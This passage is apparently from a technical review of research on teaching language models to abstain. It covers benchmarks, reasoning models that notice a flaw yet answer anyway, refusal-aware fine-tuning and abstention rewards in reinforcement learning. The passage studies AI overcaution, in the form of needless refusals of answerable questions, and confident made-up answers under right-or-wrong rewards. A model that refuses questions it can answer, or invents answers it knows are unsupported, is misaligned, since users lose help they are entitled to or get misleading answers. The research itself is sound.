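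We can't tell from these scores what the models would do if they were told that L was 3. The test gives every model the same advice to abstain when unsure, and the models may interpret it differently. Fable might abstain much more often if it were told the penalty. Open rubrics, which state the penalty, address this problem.

The results also don't show how many of Argon's abstentions were needless. Argon gave no right or wrong answer to about half of the questions. It may have been unable to answer any of them correctly, or it may have withheld many correct answers. Artificial Analysis' measures don't include forced answers, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

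The company's overall Intelligence Index instead gives accuracy on the test a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. On the figures above, Carbon scores about 10.3 of the 15 available points, Argon 9.6, Opus 9.0 and Fable 8.4. Argon is ahead of Opus on this measure, although its net score is lower. A model that always abstains would score 5 points.

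Under this weighting, a model that seldom abstains can get almost no credit for learning new answers. Suppose that, out of every hundred questions, Fable learned the answer to one on which it now abstains. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 22/32 to 22/31, because it would give the same number of wrong answers but abstain less. Its contribution to the index would stay at about 8.4 points. The same improvement would always add one point to the net score.

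### Questions with no answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has a correct answer, so the test covers only gaps in a model's knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that nobody could answer as written. It combines 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, sorted into six kinds.

| Kind | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
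| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists | What did the builders of Stonehenge call it? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer has changed since the model's training | Who is the current world chess champion? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Is it wrong to lie to protect a friend? |
| Underspecified context | The supplied information lacks a detail | A baker sells 28 loaves. How many are left? |
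| Underspecified intent | The question itself is ambiguous | What is the population of Springfield? |

Unanswerable questions avoid part of the measurement problem, because evaluators don't have to guess whether the model could have been right. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of these questions by removing everything except the final question from ordinary mathematics and science problems. They also kept the original problems, which lets them check whether a model abstains when it shouldn't.

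Kirichenko and colleagues define precision differently from the definition above. Each question has a fixed label for whether abstaining is appropriate, so abstaining on a hard but answerable physics problem counts against a model's precision even if it would have got the answer wrong. This would penalise a well-calibrated model for admitting that a problem is too hard. They found that precision was generally high, so they focused on recall.

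The evaluation covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. Abstention recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made little difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters having almost the same average recall. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining, and they abstained less on questions with outdated answers.

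A small Llama model judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so its errors may account for differences of a few points between models, but they are too few to explain the gap between near-perfect and near-zero recall.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were worse at abstaining. They compared two such models, s1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, even on mathematics and science. The reasoning models often made up missing information and then solved the resulting problem. Letting them reason for longer generally increased accuracy on answerable problems but made abstention worse.

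One likely cause is the standard training reward, which in effect sets L = 0. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Abstention recall fell after the stage that used reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

The 24% average comes from only two pairs of models, both from early 2025, and isn't a property of reasoning in general. Developers have since trained reasoning models differently, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon had low hallucination rates at a high reasoning setting, which shows that a model can reason and still abstain often. But AA-Omniscience has no questions with missing information or false premises, so it doesn't measure whether the newer models handle those better.

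### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

A reasoning model may fail to abstain because it doesn't notice that a problem is unsolvable, or because it notices and answers anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, competition-style mathematics problems altered to be unsolvable, for example by deleting a key number. They prompted the models not to introduce assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

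Even with that instruction, the models correctly abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In some failures, the model invented a missing detail, such as a handling charge, and gave a definite answer. In others, it kept rereading the problem and trying new approaches until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. On more than half of the problems where a model had run out of tokens, it could correctly abstain at one of these interruptions. Models could also do this in a notable share of the cases where they had invented an answer, and larger models did so more often. When asked why the problem was unsolvable, the models often gave the correct reason.

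That last request is leading because it tells the model that the problem is unsolvable, so a model could find the flaw only after being told that there is one. A model interrupted many times also has many chances to say "I don't know".

The stronger evidence comes from probes of the models' activations. Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems and tested whether they could tell the two apart as the reasoning went on. Accuracy rose steadily and ended above 80% for most models, compared with 50% from guessing. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator did much worse on passages without answers, though the tasks were very different. Part of the signal may come from the model's own text, because activations reflect what the model has already written, such as "the problem doesn't say what this symbol means". Either way, the information was available to the model,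 and it often answered anyway.

Liu and colleagues used this signal to monitor each model while it reasoned and to steer it towards abstaining when the problem seemed unsolvable. The table shows the results on one set of problems.

| | Abstains on unsolvable problems | | Right on solvable problems | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Before | After | Before | After |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
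| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Abstention on unsolvable problems increased by 24 to 53 percentage points, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most about 2.5 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common unsolvable problems are. For Qwen3-14B, the method adds about 24 abstentions per 100 unsolvable problems and loses about 1.5 correct answers per 100 solvable ones. Suppose every added abstention replaces a wrong answer and every lost correct answer becomes an abstention. If the two kinds of problem are equally common, the method is worthwhile when L is above about 0.06. If there are twenty solvable problems for every unsolvable one, the method loses 30 correct answers for every 24 errors it prevents, so L has to be above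 about 1.3.

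## Teaching models to say "I don't know" by example

A developer can also train a model to abstain by fine-tuning it on questions it would get wrong, with "I don't know" as the response. This is called refusal-aware instruction tuning. Ordinary instruction tuning pairs every question with the correct answer, including questions the model could not answer, so it adds to the guessing that a model already learns in pretraining. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model with ordinary fine-tuning where Blaine Willenborg was born, and it answered New York instead of Miami. A refusal-aware version replied that the answer is not known.

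### The R-Tuning recipe

R-Tuning lets the model's own mistakes decide which questions count as unknown:

1. Run the model once on every training question.
2. Compare its answer with the reference answer. If they match, the question joins the certain set. Otherwise it joins the uncertain set.
3. Write the correct answer as the response to every question, followed by "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" End with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
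4. Fine-tune with the usual loss, which is the average of −log P(token) over the answer and the closing words. The tokens of the question don't count.

In use, the model answers first, and the system then adds the "are you sure" text for the model to complete. An operator can withhold the answers that end in "unsure". A variant replaces each correct answer in the uncertain set with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is impossible to know", so the model itself abstains. Most later work uses this variant, although it discards the correct answers to the uncertain questions.

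Zhang, Diao and colleagues used nine data sets and three small models of 2023, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained on half of the topics in ParaRel (facts about people and places) or MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and tested on both halves. They compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. Their measure, average precision, ranks a model's answers by confidence and reaches 100 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one. For the largest model, it came out as follows:

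| | R-Tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics seen in training | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| MMLU, topics seen in training | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| MMLU, new topics | 77.4 | 67.4 |

The smaller models gained much less. Across the three models and four tests, R-Tuning scored higher in ten of twelve comparisons, but by less than one point in six of those ten.

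R-Tuning's most striking scores came from three collections of unanswerable questions, such as how long a Leogoteo lives in the wild (no such animal exists). The 7-billion-parameter model declined 95–99% of them, against 18–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. The replacement variant came close to that, declining at least 97% of the unanswerable questions and 90% of the MMLU questions on topics it had trained on. Most of the MMLU abstentions were sound, because the original model got only 27% of these four-option questions right and guessing gets 25%. Still, only 46% of the MMLU answers it did give were right, so at L = 1 the model scored slightly worse than one that always abstains.

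### Comparing a model with its earlier self

R-Tuning's single try is a crude test of what a model knows. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and tried several ways of turning the samples into training examples:

- **Absolute** treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, and trains the model on one of its own right answers. For other questions, the response is an apology for not being able to answer.
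- **Confidence** does the same but puts a statement such as "I'm about 90% confident" before the answers to known questions.
- **Multisample** keeps all ten samples and replaces each wrong one with an abstention. A question with nine right samples gives nine examples of answering and one of abstaining.

Yang and colleagues measure caution by comparing the model's replies before and after this training. The prudence score is how often the new model abstains on questions that neither it nor the original model answers correctly. The over-conservativeness score is how often the new model abstains on questions that the original model answered correctly. The honesty score is the average of prudence and 1 minus over-conservativeness. A model that always abstains or never abstains scores 50%.

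| Trivia questions | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits abstaining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

All three training schemes scored higher on honesty than the prompt did, and the two schemes that used more of the information in the ten samples scored higher than the one that reduced it to yes or no.

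The experiment also supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning teaches guessing. Yang and colleagues had the original model write simple questions and kept 1,000 that it answered correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning used the reference answers to the 8,000 trivia questions, and roughly a quarter of those answers were facts that the model could hardly have known. This training lowered its accuracy on the simple questions from 100% to 87.7%, while abstention training lowered it only to about 96%. Abstention training also did little damage elsewhere. On unrelated requests such as summaries and creative writing, GPT-4 rated the original model 8.62 out of 10 and two of the abstention-trained models 8.61 and 8.56.

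### Why correct answers disappear

Other groups saw larger losses. Qinyuan Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that this kind of training cut a model's accuracy on trivia questions from 45% to 29%. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, traced such losses to two conflicts in the training examples.

They call one the static conflict. Suppose a trivia collection has many questions about equally obscure kings, and the model has a 0.6 chance of getting each one right. R-Tuning tries each question once, so about 40% of them get "I don't know" and the others keep their answers. Nothing in the questions explains the difference, so the model is trained to respond in opposite ways to questions it represents almost identically. Zhu, Ma and colleagues compared the model's internal representations and found that many "I don't know" questions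 had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with a known question.

Contradictory labels alone could cause errors in either direction. The mix of examples probably helps tilt them towards abstaining, because the experiments used four "I don't know" examples for every answered one. The paper counted 45,165 of 87,622 trivia questions as known to Llama 3 8B, meaning that at least half of the model's sampled answers were right. In a training set of 2,000 known and 8,000 unknown questions, each picked at random, an unknown question is therefore 4.3 times as likely to be included as a known one. If the model knows 70% of a group of similar questions, about 65% of the training examples from that group will still have "I don't know" as the answer. A model that fits those examples closely will abstain on questions it mostly knows.

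The dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, while the labels still reflect what it could answer before training. Zhu, Ma and colleagues measured this in a rehearsal, in which they fine-tuned a copy of the model on questions it already knew well and then tested it again. On MMLU, the copy's probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had started below 0.5.

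That figure overstates the problem because it counts a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 as an improvement, although the model still doesn't know the answer. Only 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above rose, so part of the change may come from the copy spreading its probability more evenly over the four options. On the trivia questions, where the paper measured accuracy by sampling, the same amount of rehearsal improved only 12% of the questions that started below 0.5.

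### Choosing better examples

The paper's remedy, called CRaFT, is to leave out the examples most likely to cause conflict:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on each question, and its certainty. On open questions, certainty is how similar ten sampled answers are to one another.
2. Rehearse on well-known questions and measure accuracy again.
3. Drop every question that started below 0.5 and improved during the rehearsal.
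4. Keep the known questions with the highest certainty, and the unknown ones with the lowest.
5. Replace the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" and fine-tune the original model.

Step 4 separates the two groups because the model tends to be about equally certain on similar questions, even when it gets one right and the other wrong. The step also excludes questions on which the model is confidently wrong, so the model is trained to abstain where it is already uncertain, but not on the false date that it repeats every time.

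*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects examples by their gradients instead. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. If two examples' gradients point in similar directions, training on one also makes the desired response to the other more probable. GRAIT keeps the "I don't know" examples whose gradients are closest to the average direction for unknown questions. It then gives less weight to examples that would also push the model towards answering "I don't know" to known questions.

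Both papers tested Llama 3 8B on the same MMLU questions. The scores per 100 questions are calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 33.7 | −32.5 |
| R-Tuning's labels | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 42.3 | −0.9 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 43.7 | 24.5 |
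| GRAIT | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 29.7 |

Zhu, Ma and colleagues present CRaFT as a fix for needless refusals, yet here it gave 10.6 fewer right answers than R-Tuning's labels did. It gave fewer right answers in seven of eight comparisons across the paper's two models and four tests. It did better overall because it cut wrong answers by even more, but on MMLU this trade-off raises the score only when L is above about 0.9. On trivia questions at L = 1, the original Llama 3 model scored 33.6 and CRaFT scored 32.6, so someone with that penalty would have done better without the training.

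GRAIT's advantage was clearer on the older Llama 2 7B. The model trained with GRAIT gave almost as many right answers on MMLU as the one trained with CRaFT (43.5 against 43.9 per hundred questions) and 9.3 fewer wrong ones. Most of the advantage came from the choice of examples. The weighting, meant to prevent needless refusals, added between 0.3 and 1.7 right answers per hundred across the tests. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.886 between how strongly an example pushes the model towards "I don't know" on questions it can't answer and how strongly it does so on questions it can. They conclude that training can reduce needless refusals but not eliminate them.

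### The error penalty in the labels

None of these papers states an error penalty, but we can derive one from the labels. Suppose the developer writes "I don't know" whenever the model's sampled accuracy on a question is below a cutoff *c*. Under Chow's rule, a system should abstain when its chance of being right is below *t* = L/(1+L). The developer is therefore acting as though *t* = *c*, which means that

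L = *c*/(1 − *c*).

| Labelling rule | Cutoff *c* | Implied L |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' Absolute scheme | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| CRaFT and GRAIT | 0.5 | 1 |

A cutoff of one half thus makes the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one. With Yang and colleagues' cutoff of 0.1, the penalty is about a ninth of the reward, so a question that the model gets wrong nine times in ten still counts as known. Their Multisample scheme has no explicit cutoff, but it trains the model to give "I don't know" a probability of about 1 − *p*, where *p* is its chance of being right. If the model outputs its most probable response, it should abstain roughly when *p* is below one half, which again gives L = 1. This fits the results, in which Multisample abstained more than Absolute.

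Ten samples also give noisy labels near the cutoff. The model has a 0.45 chance of answering question 7 of the earlier ten examples correctly, so it should abstain at L = 1. Ten samples would still show five or more right answers about half the time, which would give the question the opposite label. With a cutoff of 0.99, ten samples are nearly useless, since a model with a 0.95 chance of being right should abstain but gets all ten right 60% of the time.

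The trained model may not follow the implied penalty closely either, because how often it abstains also depends on which known questions it is trained on and how it is fine-tuned. With the cutoff fixed at 0.5, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 3 abstained on 43% of MMLU questions after training on the known questions with the highest accuracy, 18% after training on randomly chosen ones, and 11% after training on those with the lowest accuracy. With R-Tuning's labels on trivia questions, Llama 2 abstained on 40% when Zhu, Ma and colleagues adjusted all its parameters, and on 12% when Zhu, Jiang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters.

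As with TruthRL, an operator can't adapt the trained model to different stakes by changing a setting. A hospital that wants L = 9 would have to relabel the questions and train again. R-Tuning's original form partly avoids this, since the model always gives an answer and the operator can set a threshold on the probability of "sure". *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) aims to have the model state, before it answers, the probability that it will be right. If those probabilities are calibrated, each user can apply their own threshold.

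The scores that researchers use to compare methods also penalize wrong answers. CRaFT and GRAIT report the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which simplifies to the share of right answers minus L times the share of wrong answers, where L is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. For Llama 3, L is about 4.1 on ARC-c, a set of school science questions, but only 0.7 on Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into a search engine. The penalty is therefore highest where the questions are easiest, regardless of how much an error would harm the user. Yang and colleagues' honesty score sets its penalty in almost the same way. It rises whenever the model abstains on a question that it has a lower chance of getting right than the original model's average accuracy. That accuracy was 73.7%, which gives an L of about 2.8. The score they used to judge the result therefore implies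 a penalty 25 times as high as the 0.11 implied by their Absolute labels.

### When the model can look things up

Labels based on what a model knows are poorly suited to systems that also search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt, as many do. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects abstention in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, using Qwen models on Chinese questions and Llama models on English ones. They controlled how many of the supplied passages contained the answer.

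With ten irrelevant passages, the models often abstained on questions they could answer correctly with no passages. Their confidence also became less reliable. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. When confidence was measured by agreement among sampled answers, the score on one English test was 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones and 0.026 when one of the ten was relevant. These scores leave out abstentions.

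R-Tuning made the needless refusals worse. This is unsurprising, because its labels are based on what the model could answer from memory, so the model gets no practice in judging whether a passage supplies the missing fact. Zhou and colleagues reduced needless refusals with in-context fine-tuning, which includes relevant and irrelevant passages in the training prompts. The model learns to give the correct answer if either its own knowledge or a passage supports it, and to abstain otherwise. However, better abstention didn't reliably improve calibration or overall accuracy.

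The system therefore combines training with a confidence check afterward. It compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages, then decides whether to answer from the passages, answer from memory or abstain. If the passages increase uncertainty, they may be misleading a model that already knew the answer.

### Tracing abstention to single examples

Refusal-aware tuning assumes that a small number of well-chosen examples can determine how readily a model abstains. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) tested this on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters by tracing abstention back to individual examples in ordinary instruction-tuning data.

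They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The behaviour here was the probability of abstaining on 300 questions that had no known answer or contained a false premise. One example the method ranked as encouraging abstention asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explains that a fictional character doesn't have one. An example it ranked as discouraging abstention asks whether two pieces of music are similar, "or not something you know?", and the response confidently compares them.

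Luo and colleagues took the 2.5% of examples at each end of the ranking and retrained the models with those examples deleted, counted twice or rewritten. Rewriting kept the question and changed the response to either an abstention or an answer. They made the same changes to randomly chosen examples, and kept the training order fixed so that it couldn't explain any differences.

Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses as abstentions made the models abstain on more unanswerable questions, and rewriting them as answers made the models abstain on fewer. These effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples. When the rewritten examples already encouraged abstention, the effect often appeared early and then faded as training went on.

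Influence scores can help a developer choose which examples to edit, but deleting those that appear to discourage abstention won't reliably make a model more willing to abstain. Given these results, a developer could also plausibly shift abstention by accident, for instance by adding a small batch of confident answers to obscure questions. However, the main measure was abstention recall, which doesn't count needless refusals, and the edited examples were selected deliberately, so a careless developer would be unlikely to choose similar ones by chance.

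### Carrying the habit to new domains

Zhang, Diao and colleagues describe abstaining as a "meta-skill" that a model can apply to tasks it hasn't trained on. As evidence, they report that R-Tuning also ranked answers better than ordinary fine-tuning on HaluEval, a set of questions kept out of training. Average precision was 4.6 points higher for the largest model and 1 to 2 points higher for the others.

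The results for the replacement variant allow a stricter test, because the paper also reports how often the original model was right on the questions that the trained model answered. On ParaRel topics from training, the original 13-billion-parameter model got 41.5% of all questions right. The trained model answered 44% of the questions, and the original had been right on 78.5% of those, or 34.5% of all questions. The trained model therefore abstained on 17% of the questions that the original got right (7% of all questions). On new topics, it abstained on 40% of them. For the two smaller models, the share rises from 12% on training topics to 37% on new topics, and from 16% to 49%.

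Yang and colleagues found a milder decline. When they moved the Multisample model from trivia to unambiguous search questions, prudence fell from 68% to 65% and over-conservativeness rose from 16% to 24%. The model also abstained on 86% of questions asking who wrote a scientific paper published after its training. That test has no answerable questions about papers, so a model that learned to decline every question of that form would score higher.

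The CRaFT experiments include domain shifts for both multiple-choice and open questions. The table gives Llama 3 8B's selective risk on each test, calculated from the reported right and wrong answers.

| | Original model | Prompt that permits abstaining | R-Tuning's labels | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (trained on similar questions) | 33% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| ARC-c (new) | 19% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
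| TriviaQA (trained on similar questions) | 33% | 28% | 23% | 20% |
| Natural Questions (new) | 60% | 55% | 60% | 59% |

The benefit shrinks but remains when a model trained on MMLU is tested on ARC-c, and disappears when a model trained on TriviaQA is tested on Natural Questions. CRaFT abstained on more than half of the Natural Questions, yet its remaining answers were wrong almost as often as those of the original model, which answered everything, so abstaining at random would have worked about as well. Allowing the original model to say "I don't know" worked better and required no training.

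Abstention training doesn't explain all of this failure. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, with no "I don't know" examples, also cut Llama 3's correct answers on Natural Questions from 40 to 21 per hundred, so the training seems to have made the model's answers worse as well as its choice of when to answer. Llama 2 did better under the same change of domain, with CRaFT reducing its selective risk from 71% to 59%.

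These results suggest that the tendency to abstain transfers more reliably than the ability to abstain on the right questions. This difference matters most to developers who train a model on one kind of question and release it to users who ask every kind. Almost all of the evidence comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer answering short factual questions. Larger models may transfer the skill better, since R-Tuning's gains on new topics were largest for its largest model.

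## Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

Refusal-aware tuning uses labels fixed before training, which go out of date as the model learns. Reinforcement learning grades the responses the model writes during training, so the feedback reflects what the model can currently answer. The developer still has to choose the rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these determine whether the model learns to abstain or to guess.

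### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

The standard reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else sets L and *t* to 0. Training compares several responses to each question, then raises the probability of those that score above their average and lowers the probability of the others.

The model gets question 10 of the ten examples right one time in ten. If it writes twenty responses and abstains in ten of them, the abstentions receive no reward, while the ten answers receive about one point in total. Answering has a slightly higher average reward, so the model becomes slightly more likely to answer. Repeating this step pushes the abstention rate towards zero on every question the model has any chance of getting right.

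If the model has no chance of answering a question correctly, every response earns 0 and training on that question changes nothing. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so as it learns to answer other questions, it also learns to answer the ones it can't get right.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. After training, the models abstained on at most 9% of the questions in each of three unanswerable sets, except for one model that abstained on 16% of one set. In some cases, training cut the abstention rate by more than 80%.

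In one test problem, someone erases one of several consecutive integers on a blackboard, and the problem gives the average of the rest. The original version says the integers start with 1. With that detail deleted, many answers are possible, but a model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini had made these from ordinary problems, for instance by deleting a number or making a condition vague. The reward on these problems was 1 for abstaining and 0 for answering, while ordinary problems kept the standard reward. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after standard training and after training with the mixture.

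| | Altered competition problems | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The smallest model barely learned to abstain. For the other three, accuracy on most sets of answerable mathematics problems changed by no more than 5 points, but it fell by 3 to 8 points on a set of 40 problems from a 2023 competition. All five answerable test sets were mathematics, so they don't show whether the models, which improved greatly on factual questions, also began to decline factual questions they could answer. The training data might cause some needless refusals, because about 13% of the o3-mini problems that Song and colleagues inspected had not become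 properly unanswerable.

This reward also teaches a narrower skill than Chow's rule requires. Abstaining is rewarded only if the problem has no answer, so the threshold *t* is the probability that the problem is unanswerable. A model that is 98% sure a hard problem has a solution should guess whenever its chance of being right is above 2%. To teach abstention on questions that are merely too hard, the reward for a wrong answer must be lower than the reward for abstaining.

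### Adding a third reward value

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Zhang and colleagues compared with a confidence cut-off, uses a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This sets L to 1 and *t* to 0.5. It combines this reward with a training algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable.

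Consider two groups of four responses to the same question:

| Group | Average reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of the abstention | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | −0.25 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | 0.25 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

The abstention gains when the group has more wrong answers than right ones and loses when it has fewer. This is Chow's rule at *t* = 0.5, with the model's chance of being right estimated roughly from the group. Wei and colleagues write that abstention loses in any group that contains a right answer, but the first group is a counterexample. With a right-or-wrong reward, which gives abstentions the same −1 as wrong answers, the abstention would lose in both groups.

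Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results per 100 test questions were:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuned with "I don't know" labels | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
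| Ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

The right-or-wrong reward gave the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. The ternary reward gave 3.7 fewer correct answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones, which is better for anyone whose L is above about 0.18.

The skill also transferred better than it did in the refusal-aware tuning experiments. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 69%, and the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 74% wrong. On school mathematics problems, the ternary-reward model abstained on only 3% and got 85% right, slightly more than before training. The model fine-tuned with "I don't know" labels abstained on 91% of the same problems. Transfer was weaker when the models had to answer from memory, without web pages. In that setting, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the ternary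 reward got about half of its answers to Natural Questions wrong, down from more than two-thirds before training.

Generating new responses during training seems to matter. Wei and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains on fixed pairs of a better and a worse response. This raised the CRAG score only from 5.3 to 6.8. Rebuilding the pairs after each round of training raised it to 28.0 by the third round, but it fell to 19.0 in the fourth.

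The ternary reward depends on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with simple rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got almost none of the others right. Rules mark a correct answer as wrong if the wording is unexpected. If that makes the model appear right less than half the time, the ternary reward favours abstaining even on questions the model can answer.

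### Changing the reward for abstaining

Developers can keep 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and vary the reward *a* for abstaining. Chow's formula then gives

*t* = (1 + *a*)/2, or L = (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*).

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three values of *a*. The scores below are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | *t* | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1/3 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
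|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 48.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 50.1 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 45.2 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Abstention rose with its reward, as it should, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it barely changed. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they judge balance by the score at L = 1, the penalty that a reward of 0 implies. At L = 3, the model trained for that penalty scores best, but only slightly higher than a model that always abstains. At L = 1/3, the model trained with a reward of 0 scores slightly higher than the one trained for that penalty.

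In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four options, plus "I don't know". The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Reward for abstaining | *t* | L | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
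|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.6 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.9 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining as *t* rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Before training, it got about 47% of the questions right. A model that couldn't predict which questions it would get right should behave almost this way, answering everything when *t* is below 0.47 and nothing when *t* is above it. Granite had some ability to predict this, since it got 71% of its few answers right at a reward of 0.

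Jha and colleagues emphasise that Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% at the highest reward, but the 32.5% comes from the untrained model without an "I don't know" option. Adding the option alone cut wrong answers to 27.3%, with 65.4% right. Compared with that baseline, training removed 17.0 wrong answers and 17.4 right ones per 100 questions, so it helps only if L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above about 1. At L = 1.9, the penalty implied by the reward of 0.3, the trained model scores 28.9 and the untrained model with the option scores 14.7.

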